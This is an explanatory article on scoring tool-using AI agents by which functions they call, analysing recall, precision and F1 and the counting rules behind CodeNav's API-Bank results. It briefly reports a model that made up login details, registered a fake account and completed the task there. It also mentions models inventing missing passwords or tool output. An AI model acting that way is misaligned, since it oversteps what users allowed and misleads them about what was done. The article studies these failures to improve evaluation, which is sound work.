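# Scoring tool-using agents by which functions they call: recall, precision and F1 without arguments or results

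## What is a tool call, and in how many ways can it be wrong?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can run functions in other software, such as a calendar or a search engine, and use the results. Researchers call these functions tools. They compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with recorded solutions and a grading rule. One of the simplest rules compares only the names of the functions the agent called with the names in the recorded solution. The comparison is used to calculate recall, precision and F1, which have long been used to evaluate search engines. A name-only score is any of these three calculated from function names alone.

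Gupta, Weihs and Kembhavi (2024) graded an agent this way in *CodeNav*. Their agent searches a code repository for useful functions and writes code that calls them. On two of their three benchmarks, they checked whether the agent called the right functions, but not whether it passed the right inputs or got the right results. How useful such a score is depends on how often an agent picks the right functions but gets something else wrong.

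### How an agent uses tools

The agent starts with a user's request and a list of functions, each with a short description. The model outputs a tool call, which is one use of one function. Software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then makes another call or writes its answer. CodeNav's agent, for instance, continues until it issues a "done" action or reaches the user's step limit.

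*API-Bank* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of everyday functions such as alarms and hotel bookings, gives this loop in pseudo-code. After each message from the user, the model decides whether it needs a function. If it does, it reduces the request to a few keywords and searches for a suitable function, and it can search again or give up if nothing fits. It then reads the function's documentation, generates a call and checks the result. If the result is unsatisfactory, it can revise the call and try again before it replies to the user. The model can skip the search when there are few enough functions to describe in its input.

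Many agents also check a proposed call before executing it. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how people build agents, describes a loop in which the call must first fit the function's schema, a formal description of the arguments the function takes and their types. The call may also have to pass policy rules, such as one requiring a person to confirm a payment. The agent then executes the call, which changes both the outside world and the agent's memory for the next round.

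### The parts of one call

A call that sets an alarm in API-Bank looks like this:

`AddAlarm(token='k7m2p9x4q1w8z3t6b5', time='2023-05-09 06:30:00')`

The function name is AddAlarm. The brackets contain two arguments, named token and time, each with a value. After it runs, the function returns a tool result, which for AddAlarm is just a success or failure message.

Other functions return something the agent needs later. GetUserToken takes a username and password and returns an 18-character token unique to each user. Li and colleagues required the token for functions that touch personal data, as a stand-in for a real login. To set an alarm, an agent therefore has to call GetUserToken and copy the token from the result into the next call.

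API-Bank's software logs every call in four fields: the function name, the input, the output and the exception, which is the error (if any) that stopped the function from running. A call has the same parts even if the agent doesn't write it in the bracketed format above. For example, CodeNav's agent writes ordinary Python code, and it uses one of these functions by creating the corresponding object and running that object's "call" method.

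### Reference calls, and an example

A benchmark grades a run by comparing it with reference calls, which are the calls its creators recorded as a correct solution. A model can draft these calls. For the first version of API-Bank, ChatGPT wrote dialogues that included the calls, and human reviewers then checked the format, the logic and whether each call made sense. About half of the material was discarded. ChatGPT had also only guessed what the functions would return, so Li and colleagues ran the remaining calls and recorded the real results. The finished reference contains names, arguments and results, but a name-only score uses only the names.

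The task below is invented, though its functions come from API-Bank. On Monday 8 May 2023 a user asks an assistant to set alarms for 6:30 and 7:00 the next morning and to cancel Tuesday's budget review, which would have run from 14:00 to 15:00 in Room 4 with Ana Ruiz and Tom Beck. The user supplies a username and password. The reference calls are:

| Call | Function name | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
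| 1 | GetUserToken | username='ninapark', password='pass456' | 'k7m2p9x4q1w8z3t6b5' |
| 2 | AddAlarm | token='k7m2p9x4q1w8z3t6b5', time='2023-05-09 06:30:00' | success |
| 3 | AddAlarm | token='k7m2p9x4q1w8z3t6b5', time='2023-05-09 07:00:00' | success |
| 4 | DeleteMeeting | token='k7m2p9x4q1w8z3t6b5', meeting_topic='Budget review', start_time='2023-05-09 14:00:00', end_time='2023-05-09 15:00:00', location='Room 4', attendees=['Ana Ruiz', 'Tom Beck'] | success |

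The arguments of DeleteMeeting follow the pattern that API-Bank uses for adding and querying meetings. Every later call includes the token from call 1, and the two AddAlarm calls differ only in the time. The reference sequence, reduced to function names, is GetUserToken, AddAlarm, AddAlarm, DeleteMeeting.

### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made, so it is low when the agent leaves out calls it should have made. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match a reference call, so it is low when the agent makes calls that are not in the reference.

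A smaller task, in which no function occurs twice, shows the arithmetic. A user wants today's price of a share emailed to a colleague, and the reference calls are GetToday, QueryStock and SendEmail. The agent skips GetToday and guesses the date. It calls QueryStock, looks up the company with SearchEngine and Wiki, and finishes with SendEmail. Two of the three reference functions appear among the agent's calls, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. Two of the agent's four calls are to reference functions, so precision is 2/4, or 0.50.

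F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, or twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.57. The harmonic mean is used because it stays closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average does. If the agent had called thirty different functions, including the three correct ones, recall would be 1 and precision 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, while F1 would be 0.18.

When a function occurs more than once, as AddAlarm does in the alarm task, the count also needs a rule for repeats. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the email went to the right colleague or whether the agent guessed the date correctly.

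### Six levels at which a run can be right

A run can fail at any of six levels. The table gives one example of a failure at each level for the alarm task, and the last column shows whether that failure changes the list of function names.

| Level | Example of a failure | Does the list of names change? |
|---|---|---|
| Function names | The agent calls AddReminder where it needed AddAlarm | Yes |
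| Argument names | It writes alarm_time where the function expects time | No |
| Argument values | It sets the first alarm for 18:30 | No |
| Execution without error | The alarm service is down and call 3 returns an error | No, unless the agent tries again |
| Use of the results | DeleteMeeting returns "failed" and the agent reports that the meeting is off | No |
| Final state or answer | Both alarms exist, but in another person's account | Not necessarily |

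A name-only score covers only one of the six levels, function names. A failure at another level may still affect the score, as when an error leads the agent to repeat a call, but the score then reflects the extra call rather than the error itself.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports seven recurring types of error from an earlier study called ToolScan. Three of them change the list of function names: too few calls, repeated calls and invented function names. Another three are arguments with the wrong name, type or value, which leave the list unchanged. The seventh is output in an invalid format. Its effect on a name-only score depends on the software that extracts the calls, which may not count a call it cannot parse.

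Software can catch wrong argument names much more easily than wrong argument values. If the agent passes AddAlarm an argument named alarm_time, which isn't in the schema, a validator can reject the call. An alarm for 18:30 fits the schema, so the function runs and returns "success" even if the user wanted a different time. In *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, human annotators sorted GPT-4o's incorrect calls on a set of simple tasks into syntactic errors, which violate the schema, and semantic errors, which conform to it but make no sense for the task. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), which trains models to use tools on medical images, has a similar category for semantic errors, in which the model passes well-formed coordinates for the wrong part of the body.

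Argument mistakes of this sort can be common even when the choice of function is mostly sound. *Agent Seer* (2026) generates tool-use scenarios from tool specifications, and its evaluation graded the choice of tool separately from the arguments. The choice was correct on 77% of records, but the arguments were perfect on only 42%, so at least 35% of records had the right tool with flawed arguments. When the researchers classified each record with faulty arguments by its weakest aspect, 223 had inaccurate values and only 11 had inaccurate argument names, which means most of the flaws were of a kind that a schema check lets through. These records come from one generating pipeline, so the exact proportions may not carry over to agents working on a user's request.

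Sometimes no correct value is available yet. *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* (2024) includes an API-Bank conversation with one of the user's messages removed. The user wants to check an alarm and has given a username but no password, and GetUserToken needs both. The model can ask for the password or make one up. If it makes one up, the function name will still be the expected one.

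A call can run without error even when its arguments are wrong, as the 18:30 alarm does, and a correct call can fail because the service behind it is down. A thorough grader therefore makes several checks. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibank*, an adaptation of API-Bank's own evaluator, makes them in sequence. It first compares the function name with the reference and marks the call wrong if they differ. A name-only score includes only this check. If the names match, the evaluator runs the call and counts an error as a failure. It then compares the result with the recorded one, under a rule specific to that function. Li and colleagues describe two of these rules. The time given to AddAlarm must match exactly, but ToolSearcher, which looks up other functions, can be given any keywords that produce the right output.

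An agent can make a correct call, get a correct result and still handle that result badly. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has two labels for such failures. In "Result-Ignore" the model calls the tool but leaves the returned data out of its answer. In "Output-Fabrication" it calls the tool but adds details that the tool never returned. On tasks that need a tool, the benchmark counts a response as correct only if the model calls the expected tool and uses the returned data. *MEDVISTAGYM* has a related category for models that call the tools correctly but then reach a wrong conclusion through faulty reasoning.

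The last level is the final state of the system, or the final answer, which is what the user cares about. An outcome score checks this level directly, regardless of which calls the agent made. It can disagree with a name-only score in either direction, because an agent may call the right functions and still fail the task, or complete the task with different functions from those in the reference.

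Li and colleagues describe a run that was right at some levels and wrong at others. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to add an item to a user's agenda but did not have the user's account details. It made up a username and password, and GetUserToken failed because no such account existed. The model then searched for a function that creates accounts, registered the made-up user, and added the agenda item to that account. The final call worked correctly, but the real user's agenda was still empty. Judged by function names alone, the run includes both calls the task required, GetUserToken and AddAgenda.

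## How is the name-only score computed, and why were arguments and results left out?

To compute CodeNav's score on API-Bank, a grader compares two lists of function names, one for the calls the agent made and one for the reference calls. Gupta and colleagues match the names "counting multiplicities", so a function that occurs twice in both lists gives two matches. Recall is matches divided by reference calls, precision is matches divided by calls made, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Precision is 0 if the agent made no calls, and F1 is 0 if precision and recall are both 0.

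For each function name, the number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the reference and in the agent's calls. If the reference has two AddAlarm calls and the agent made four, there are two matches and two calls left over. The grader then adds up the matches for all the names. This is multiset matching (a multiset is a collection in which an item can occur more than once but the order doesn't matter). An agent that cancels the budget review before it sets the alarms therefore gets the same score as one that sets the alarms first.

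### A shorter formula for F1

Let M be the number of matches, A the number of calls the agent made and G the number of reference calls. Precision is M/A and recall is M/G. Their product is M²/(AG), and their sum is M(A + G)/(AG). Dividing twice the product by the sum cancels AG and one M, which leaves:

F1 = 2M / (A + G)

This F1 score is the Dice coefficient, a standard measure of how much two collections overlap, applied here to multisets. It is 1 when the two lists contain the same names the same number of times and 0 when they have no name in common. Swapping the two lists swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

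The short form makes it easy to calculate how much each kind of mistake lowers F1. With four reference calls, as in the alarm task, one extra call gives an F1 of 8/9, or 0.89. One missing call gives 6/7, or 0.86. Calling a wrong function in place of a right one gives 6/8, or 0.75, because it counts as both a missing call and an extra one. Each mistake lowers F1 less as the reference gets longer. With 20 reference calls, one missing call still leaves an F1 of 0.97, even if that call mattered most to the user.

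### Three runs of the alarm task

The reference for the alarm task is GetUserToken, AddAlarm, AddAlarm, DeleteMeeting. Here are three possible runs:

| Run | Calls made | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sets only one of the two alarms | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.857 |
| The agent sets four alarms where the user wanted two | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| The agent calls the right functions but gets both alarm times wrong | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

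The run with both times wrong gets a perfect score, although neither alarm will go off when the user wanted it. The run with a missing alarm scores lower, although the user gets one correct alarm. The run with four alarms has the lowest F1 of the three, although if the four include the correct two, the user is woken on time and only has to delete the others. For this task, F1 nearly reverses the order in which the user would probably rank the runs.

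### Earlier name-only scores, and API-Bank's original check

Researchers used name-only scores before CodeNav. *HuggingGPT* (2023) describes a system in which a language model plans which other AI models to run, for example an image captioner followed by a speech synthesiser. Its evaluation included precision, recall and F1 on the names of the planned steps, and left out the arguments for simplicity. For requests whose steps form a branching graph, it also used GPT-4 to judge each plan, since several plans can be right and F1 alone doesn't allow for that. *TaskBench* (2023), a benchmark for planning with tools, has a similar score called Node F1, which compares the predicted tools with the reference set.

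Gupta and colleagues took their F1 for one benchmark directly from *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tasks that combine 33 tools for images, text, audio and web look-ups. Tanmay Gupta co-wrote both papers. The original m&m's score compares sets of names, so it ignores repeated names, while the score for API-Bank counts them.

API-Bank originally used a much stricter test. Li and colleagues reset the databases to their default values before each evaluation and compared the model's calls with the ones that annotators had written. A call was correct only if it made the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returned the same results, so the alarm set for 18:30 would fail. The main metric was accuracy, the share of predicted calls that passed. Li and colleagues stated that a wrong argument can leave the user's request unfulfilled, just as a wrong function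 name can.

This test needs working functions. Senior engineers spent 98 person-days building API-Bank's 73 functions. Results from search engines and other outside sources change from day to day, so Li and colleagues recorded them at one point in time and hard-coded them into the functions.

### What CodeNav changed

API-Bank was designed for chat. In its usual form, the model reads the start of a conversation and must produce the next message or call. CodeNav's agent doesn't chat with a user, so Gupta and colleagues changed the test in several ways.

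Gupta and colleagues started with 214 dialogues from the part of API-Bank that gives the model descriptions of the functions, and kept the 186 in which the assistant makes at least one call after the user's last message. The agent received the conversation up to that message, and the sandbox (the isolated copy of the software in which the functions run) was in the state the conversation had reached by then. The agent then had to make all the remaining calls. API-Bank's usual agents write each call in a fixed format, which the researchers describe as JSON, a common text format for data. CodeNav's agent wrote Python instead, and the researchers graded only the names of the functions it called, "for ease of evaluation".

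The original check can also be used when models write Python. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had models call API-Bank's functions in Python and compared the output of each call with the correct output. That test was easier to grade because the model made only one call at a time. CodeNav's agent could make several calls, in a different order from the reference and with some failed attempts, so a grader would first have to match its results to the reference calls. A grader could instead have compared the databases at the end of the run with the databases after the reference calls. Either method would have taken more work, but the information was available because CodeNav's agent was already running the functions in API-Bank's sandbox. "Ease of evaluation" seems to me the literal reason for leaving out arguments and results.

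Wang and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 that CodeNav used and found that 76.7% of its single Python calls produced the correct output. A strong model of the time, writing Python, therefore still got nearly a quarter of API-Bank's calls wrong under this stricter check. The figure isn't directly comparable with CodeNav's F1, because the two tests use different selections of dialogues and ask for different numbers of calls.

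### CodeNav's results and what they support

The experiment compared two ways of telling an agent about the functions it could call. In the "tool-use" condition, the agent's input described every function in detail. In the "code-use" condition, the input described the code library more briefly, and the agent had to search the source code for the rest. Both agents ran on a GPT-4 model from November 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest.

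| Benchmark | What the score checks | Code-use | Tool-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | Function names (F1) | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 88.5 ± 0.7 |
| m&m's | Function names (F1) | 80.6 ± 5.1 | 79.6 ± 2.3 |
| M3ToolEval | Final answer (% correct) | 81.7 ± 4.9 | 83.7 ± 2.8 |

Each figure is the mean of three evaluations, and the ± value is twice the standard deviation across them. On API-Bank, the code-use agent had a precision of 84.0 and a recall of 89.3, against 86.6 and 93.6 for the tool-use agent. (The harmonic means of these pairs are slightly higher than the F1 scores in the table, as expected if F1 is averaged per task.) The code-use agent also took about two more steps per task.

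Gupta and colleagues concluded that code-use is competitive with tool-use, even though the agent has to find the functions itself. On their project page, they called it "fairly competitive" and expected better models to narrow the gap further. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger on some benchmarks than on others.

API-Bank has the only gap in the table that is clearly larger than the variation between runs, but it is also the benchmark where a name-only score suits the comparison least. The code-use agent's library description for API-Bank listed every function's name with a short summary of its purpose, so the agent did not have to discover which functions existed. The tool-use agent's description added the arguments, their types and the return values. The two conditions differed mainly in what the agent knew about arguments at the start, but the score left arguments out. The code-use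 agent could look up the arguments in the source code, but its F1 doesn't measure whether it filled them in correctly. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the difficulty of discovering functions, which is a less convincing explanation here than on m&m's.

On m&m's, the library description summarised the kinds of function available without naming the functions, so the agent had to find the right ones. F1 is a reasonable measure of whether it succeeded. The two conditions had about the same F1.

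A further experiment on m&m's illustrates the limits of name-only scoring. Gupta and colleagues gave the code-use agent increasingly detailed information about the functions. F1 was 78.1 with function names alone and 80.8 with names and descriptions. Adding function signatures, which list the arguments, left F1 almost unchanged at 80.7, while the average number of steps fell from 6.9 to 6.1. Perhaps the signatures saved the agent some searches or failed attempts. They may also have led to more accurate arguments, but a name-only score doesn't measure that.

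The score on m&m's also depends on a summary of the code, which the agent writes at the end to put its solution into the format the benchmark's evaluation requires. A poor summary can therefore lower the score of an agent that used the right functions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, F1 fell to 23.0, and they found that when runs failed, it was often because the agent had not summarised its actions properly.

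M3ToolEval is the only one of the three benchmarks that measures whether the agent finished its tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote its 82 tasks, which include web browsing, travel planning and financial calculations. They count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the solution. The two-point gap between the conditions equals fewer than two tasks. With so few tasks, each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, so the true gap could be several points in either direction.

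Together, the results are decent evidence that an agent that searches a small code library can choose functions about as well as one given the full descriptions. Only the M3ToolEval results are evidence that it also completes tasks about as well. We can't tell from the published API-Bank scores how many alarms, appointments or bookings were correct.

### The case for ignoring arguments

Gupta and colleagues give fuller reasons when describing m&m's than when describing API-Bank. They found that scores based on argument names and values were unreliable because free-form code can specify the same arguments in many ways.

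This is a real difficulty for a grader that reads the code as text. Their example of an API-Bank call is `aa.call(token, content, time, location)`, where all four arguments are variables that the agent defined earlier, so the line doesn't contain their values. Another agent might write the time out in full, and a third might calculate it from today's date, but all three calls could have the same effect. Argument names can also be missing, because Python lets a caller pass values in order without naming them.

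Ma and colleagues also scored argument names, even for models that wrote code. Their software parsed the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, and extracted the function and argument names. They were much more cautious about argument values and put those scores in an appendix with a warning. Some of their tools take free text, such as the prompt for an image generator, and an exact comparison with one reference prompt counts an equally good prompt as wrong if it is worded differently.

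Running the code solves part of this problem. The function receives definite values when it runs, no matter how the agent wrote the call, and software can log those values. An alarm time is then easy to compare with the reference, but someone would still have to judge whether free text, such as the body of an email, means the right thing. So the objection is strong for m&m's, which has many free-text arguments, and considerably weaker for API-Bank, where many arguments are times, names or account tokens.

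### The case for ignoring results

Gupta and colleagues say they did not grade answers because many m&m's queries have no single correct one. For example, many different pictures would suit a user who asks for a shark for the cover of a children's book. Some tools also return different results each time they run. The choice of functions is easier to compare. When a query had several correct reference programs, Gupta and colleagues used the one that best matched the agent's.

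In *FinMCP-Bench*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that questions in financial research and advice are open-ended and have no standard answers, so they evaluate tool use instead. Their benchmark has 613 samples and 65 financial tools, which models reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They report recall, precision and F1 on sets of tool names, along with the share of runs that exactly match the reference's tools and their grouping. A large Qwen3 model had the best overall F1, 64.3%, and matched the reference exactly on 25.9% of samples.

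Zhu and colleagues' reason applies well to the final answer, since two competent advisers could recommend different portfolios to the same client. It applies much less well to arguments. If a client asks about a particular fund, the agent has to look up that fund, whatever advice it then gives. People can also judge an answer without a reference answer. When Zhu and colleagues built the benchmark, two experts rated each sample on five criteria, including the reliability of the answer, and both had to give at least four out of five on every criterion. The objection to rating each new model's answers this way is practical, since it would be slow and expensive.

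Leaving results out also helps a developer who wants to know whether a model chooses sensible tools, because an agent can choose the right tool and still get a bad result if the tool is unreliable. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for lacking reference plans, which made it hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad plan or a faulty tool. Tool failures appear to be common in their own data. They started with 1,565 plans that three annotators had all approved, and removed 349 of them (22%) because they gave poor results when run. In many of these cases, a tool in the middle of the plan had returned something wrong or empty. An outcome score would have counted such failures against the agent.

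### Cost

Gupta and colleagues estimated that running CodeNav with GPT-4 on all of the roughly 800 m&m's tasks could cost $150 to $200. Because they ran each experiment three times, they used a random sample of 200 tasks to keep the cost down. This cost came from running the model, so it would have been the same however they graded the output.

A name-only score saves more work when the tools don't exist yet. A grader can compare names without running anything, so a benchmark needs only a list of tools and some reference plans. According to Ma and colleagues, TaskBench provides no implementations of its tools, and its queries refer to placeholder files such as "example.png" that don't exist. Scoring outcomes there would require a great deal of extra engineering. This reason for comparing only names is weaker for CodeNav, because Li and colleagues had already built API-Bank's functions and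 the agent was running them.

### Reporting names and arguments separately

Name-only scores remain in use. *GRAFT* (2026), which trains language models to plan sequences of tools, reports a Tool F1 computed from sets of tool names. It also reports measures that depend on order, such as the number of correct tools before the first mistake.

Other researchers score arguments separately. *From Intent to Execution* (2026), a paper on composing multi-agent workflows, reports precision and recall for the predicted tools and a separate F1 for argument names. In two of its three groups of tasks, tool precision was 0.74 and 0.90, while argument-name F1 was only 0.35 and 0.45. The argument-name F1 doesn't measure whether the values were right, but it needs no working tools or standard answers.

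## Which calls are counted, and how much do the counting rules change the score?

Two graders can compute different F1 scores from the same runs if they treat repeated calls or call order differently, or average over tasks differently. If the agent writes code, they may also disagree on how many calls it made. CodeNav's two conditions differed by about three points on API-Bank, and changing a counting rule can easily move a score by more than that.

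### Repeats and order

CodeNav's score on API-Bank uses multiset matching, so every repeat counts and order doesn't matter. The simplest alternative is to reduce each list to its set of distinct names and compute F1 from those sets. The reference for the alarm task then becomes GetUserToken, AddAlarm and DeleteMeeting.

A grader can also take order into account. One way is to replace the number of matches in the formula with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of names that occurs in both lists in the same order, with other calls allowed in between. A cruder way is to compare the two lists position by position and report the share of reference calls whose name matches the agent's call at the same position.

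Here are the four rules applied to five runs of the alarm task:

| Run | Set F1 | Multiset F1 | Subsequence F1 | Share correct by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm is missing | 1 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.5 |
| The agent sets four alarms, then cancels the meeting | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| The agent cancels the meeting before it sets the alarms | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The first and last calls are swapped | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
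| The agent calls GetToday, then makes the four reference calls | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.25 |

Set matching gives a perfect score whether the agent sets one alarm, two or four. This is a serious flaw when each repeated call does separate work, as it does here. It matters less for functions like SearchEngine, where an agent might reasonably need three searches to find something that takes one in the reference.

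In the fourth run, the agent tries to cancel the meeting before it has a token, so the cancellation can't succeed. A score of 0.5 describes this run better than 1. But subsequence matching also lowers the third run's score by a quarter, even though the user gets everything they asked for. A grader can't determine from the names alone whether a change of order is harmful.

Matching by position is the most fragile of the four. A single call to GetToday at the start moves every later call down one place, and the score falls to 0.25. The same call at the end of the run would not change the score, because there is no reference call to compare it with.

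### Which rules are in use

In FinMCP-Bench, Zhu and colleagues compare sets of tool names, as Ma and colleagues did in the original m&m's score, so repeated calls to the same tool count once. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 7.3 calls per multi-tool sample. If a client wants to compare five funds and the agent looks up only one of them with the right tool, the set of names is still complete.

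Sets lose less information when they contain arguments as well as names, because two AddAlarm calls with different times are then different items. Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use*, a documentation page for an evaluation library, describes an F1 score that ignores order but requires both the name and the parameters to match. A stricter score in the same library is 0 if the calls are in the wrong order. In one of the page's examples, the agent makes both expected calls and one extra call, and the page gives the F1 as 0.67. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 should be 0.8 by the page's own formula.

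*SEAL* (Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2024), a testbed that combines five earlier tool-use benchmarks, counts repeated calls to the same tool separately and ignores the order of calls. It reports recall for the calls but not precision, so extra calls do not directly lower the score.

The Pydantic Evals library lets the user choose the rule. According to Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, the "exact" mode gives 1 if the two lists of names are identical and 0 otherwise. The "any_order" mode calculates multiset F1, as CodeNav does, and the default, "in_order", calculates subsequence F1. The library has no mode for plain sets. The run with the first and last calls swapped therefore scores 0 under "exact", 0.5 under "in_order" and 1 under "any_order".

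*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, a library that also treats the calls as a multiset. Users can match calls by name alone or check the arguments too, and they can list several accepted routes for one task. If they choose a non-default way of comparing arguments, the library adds a suffix to the score's name so that nobody averages different scores by accident.

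AuditKIT also pairs calls in the way that gives the most matches. This is trivial when only names are compared, because any AddAlarm call can be paired with any other, but it matters when arguments count. Suppose one reference call accepts an alarm at any time and another requires 7:00, and the agent sets alarms for 7:00 and then 6:30. A grader that pairs each call with the first reference call it fits might pair the 7:00 alarm with the flexible reference call. The 6:30 alarm doesn't fit the other one, so the grader finds only one match where two were possible. Arora and colleagues reviewed the code of eight other evaluation tools and found that three pair calls greedily in this way, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a well-known benchmark for tool calls.

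*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks that involve images, also matches calls one to one, and only if they are to the same tool. The step at which a call happens makes no difference, so an agent that gets a call wrong and corrects it later still gets the match. The text of the two calls, including the arguments, must also be similar enough, so the score doesn't depend on tool names alone.

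NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.eval.tool_call_parser*, a module for evaluating models trained to call tools, matches calls by position. A missing call scores zero, and calls beyond the length of the reference do not affect the score. This is reasonable for a test that expects one or two calls in a fixed order, but for a long agent run it would have the problems in the last column of the table above.

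### Averaging over tasks

A benchmark also needs a rule for combining the scores of many tasks. A per-task average is the mean of the F1 scores of the individual tasks. For a pooled average, the grader adds up the matches, the calls made and the reference calls over all tasks, and computes F1 once. The two can differ considerably even with only two tasks:

| | Reference calls | Calls made | Matches | F1 |
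|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Both tasks pooled | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.571 |

The per-task average is 0.75. The pooled average is lower because nine of the ten reference calls belong to the task that went badly.

Pooling also makes the score sensitive to single runs that go wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with four reference calls each. The agent does 99 tasks perfectly but gets stuck on the last one and makes 400 calls, including the correct four. The per-task average F1 is 0.99 and the pooled F1 is 0.67. A per-task average is the better choice if each task stands for one user's request. Pooling makes more sense if each call costs money and the developer wants to know what share of all calls was useful.

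Zhou and colleagues pool recall and precision over 211 runs, whose references contain 1,337 calls. When figures are pooled, recall divided by precision equals the number of calls made divided by the number of reference calls, because the number of matches cancels. On M³-Bench, GPT-5 Mini had a recall of 0.481 and a precision of 0.238, so it made about twice as many calls as the references contain. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a recall of 0.193 and a precision of 0.480, so it made about 40% as many calls as the references contain.

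A third way to get an overall F1 is to average precision and recall over the tasks, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the two-task example, average precision is 1 and average recall is 0.667, so F1 is 0.8. The same two runs can therefore have an F1 of 0.571, 0.75 or 0.8.

Macro-averaging can explain an apparent inconsistency in CodeNav's results. On m&m's, the tool-use agent had a precision of 82.9 and a recall of 81.7. Their harmonic mean is 82.3, but Gupta and colleagues report an F1 of 79.6, which is lower than both the precision and the recall. They describe the score as macro-averaged, meaning it is the mean of separately computed F1 scores, and such a mean can never be higher than the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall. In FinMCP-Bench, by contrast, each F1 is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall printed beside it. The best overall F1,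 64.3, follows from a precision of 60.2 and a recall of 68.9.

"Macro F1" can mean either the mean of the F1 scores for each task or the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) showed that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. The paper is about averages over categories in classification, but the arithmetic is the same for tasks. The difference is largest when precision is low on some tasks and recall is low on others. For example, if an agent makes only one of 100 necessary calls on half of its tasks, and makes the one necessary call along with 99 useless ones on the other half, every task has an F1 of about 0.02, so the mean F1 is about 0.02. Average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, and so is their harmonic mean. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites several papers that used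 the second formula, so comparing F1 scores from two papers requires checking which formula each one used.

### Finding the calls when an agent writes code

All of these rules need a list of calls, which can be difficult to extract. Even when each call is a separate JSON object, different model families mark calls differently. NVIDIA's parser tries each known format in turn. If none fits, it looks for any JSON object with a "name" field. If it finds nothing plausible, it returns an empty list. The fallback could mistake other data for a call, such as a JSON object that gives a meeting attendee's name.

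If the agent writes a program, the grader can parse the text of the program or log the functions that run. The two methods often disagree:

- A user asks for the prices of fifty shares, and the agent writes one QueryStock call inside a loop. A parser finds one call, while a log contains fifty.
- The agent defines a helper function that calls AddAlarm, and uses the helper twice. A parser finds AddAlarm once, and may also find two calls to a function that isn't in the reference. A log contains two AddAlarm calls.
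- The program contains a call that runs only under some condition, and the condition is never true. A parser finds the call, but the log doesn't contain it.

A loop alone can bring a multiset score close to zero. If the reference has fifty QueryStock calls and the grader parses the agent's loop as one call, F1 is 2/51, or 0.04. F1 is the same if the reference comes from parsing a program with a loop and the agent's fifty calls come from a log. Set matching gives 1 in both cases, which is an advantage when scoring agents that write code.

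Gupta and colleagues reduced these problems with instructions to the agent. For m&m's, they told it to use only the available functions and not to implement new ones, which rules out helper functions. For API-Bank, they told it to use only the "call" method of each class and not to define or modify any functions. These rules make the calls easier to identify, but they also remove some of the freedom that makes code attractive for agents.

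The log must contain the agent's calls and no others. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes an experiment in training models to use tools, in which the researchers first put the call counter in the function that runs tests in the sandbox. The reward function, which grades the finished program, used the same function, so the counter added the grader's runs to the agent's. The researchers then moved the counter to the two places where the agent itself requests a tool. In one diagnostic run, the moved counter recorded 788 calls through one interface and none through the other, a zero that the misplaced counter could have hidden. The training library's "tool_calls" metric couldn't be used instead, because it measures elapsed seconds.

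Many systems now log each tool execution as a "span", monitoring software's record of one operation. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes code that finds the spans of a medical-document agent whose names begin with "execute_tool" and extracts the diagnoses and medications that the tools returned. Pydantic's evaluators read similar spans and skip calls that the agent proposed but the software never ran.

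Researchers also count different units. *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the causes of patterns in time series, counts executions of Python programs. Running the same program twice adds two to the count, and displaying a program without running it adds nothing. Running a program that calls a function fifty times in a loop would still add only one.

### Recent tests of agents that call tools from code

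*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on 309 BFCL tasks. Each model did the tasks once with JSON calls and once with a Python script. The functions were stand-ins that returned their own arguments, and the scorer read the function names and argument values from the script's printed output. A task counted as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments, which is stricter than a name-only score.

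Eleven of the models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON. The other three did much worse. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1% and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. All three tended to write the two characters "\n" where a script needs a line break, so any script of more than one line failed with a syntax error. Patel and colleagues counted a script with an error as zero correct calls. That fairly measures whether the agent would work, because those scripts did not run, but it is weak evidence about whether the models can choose functions, which they had done well in JSON.

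The same rule penalizes runtime errors more harshly. A script that makes three correct calls and then crashes on its last line also scores zero, although a log would contain all three calls.

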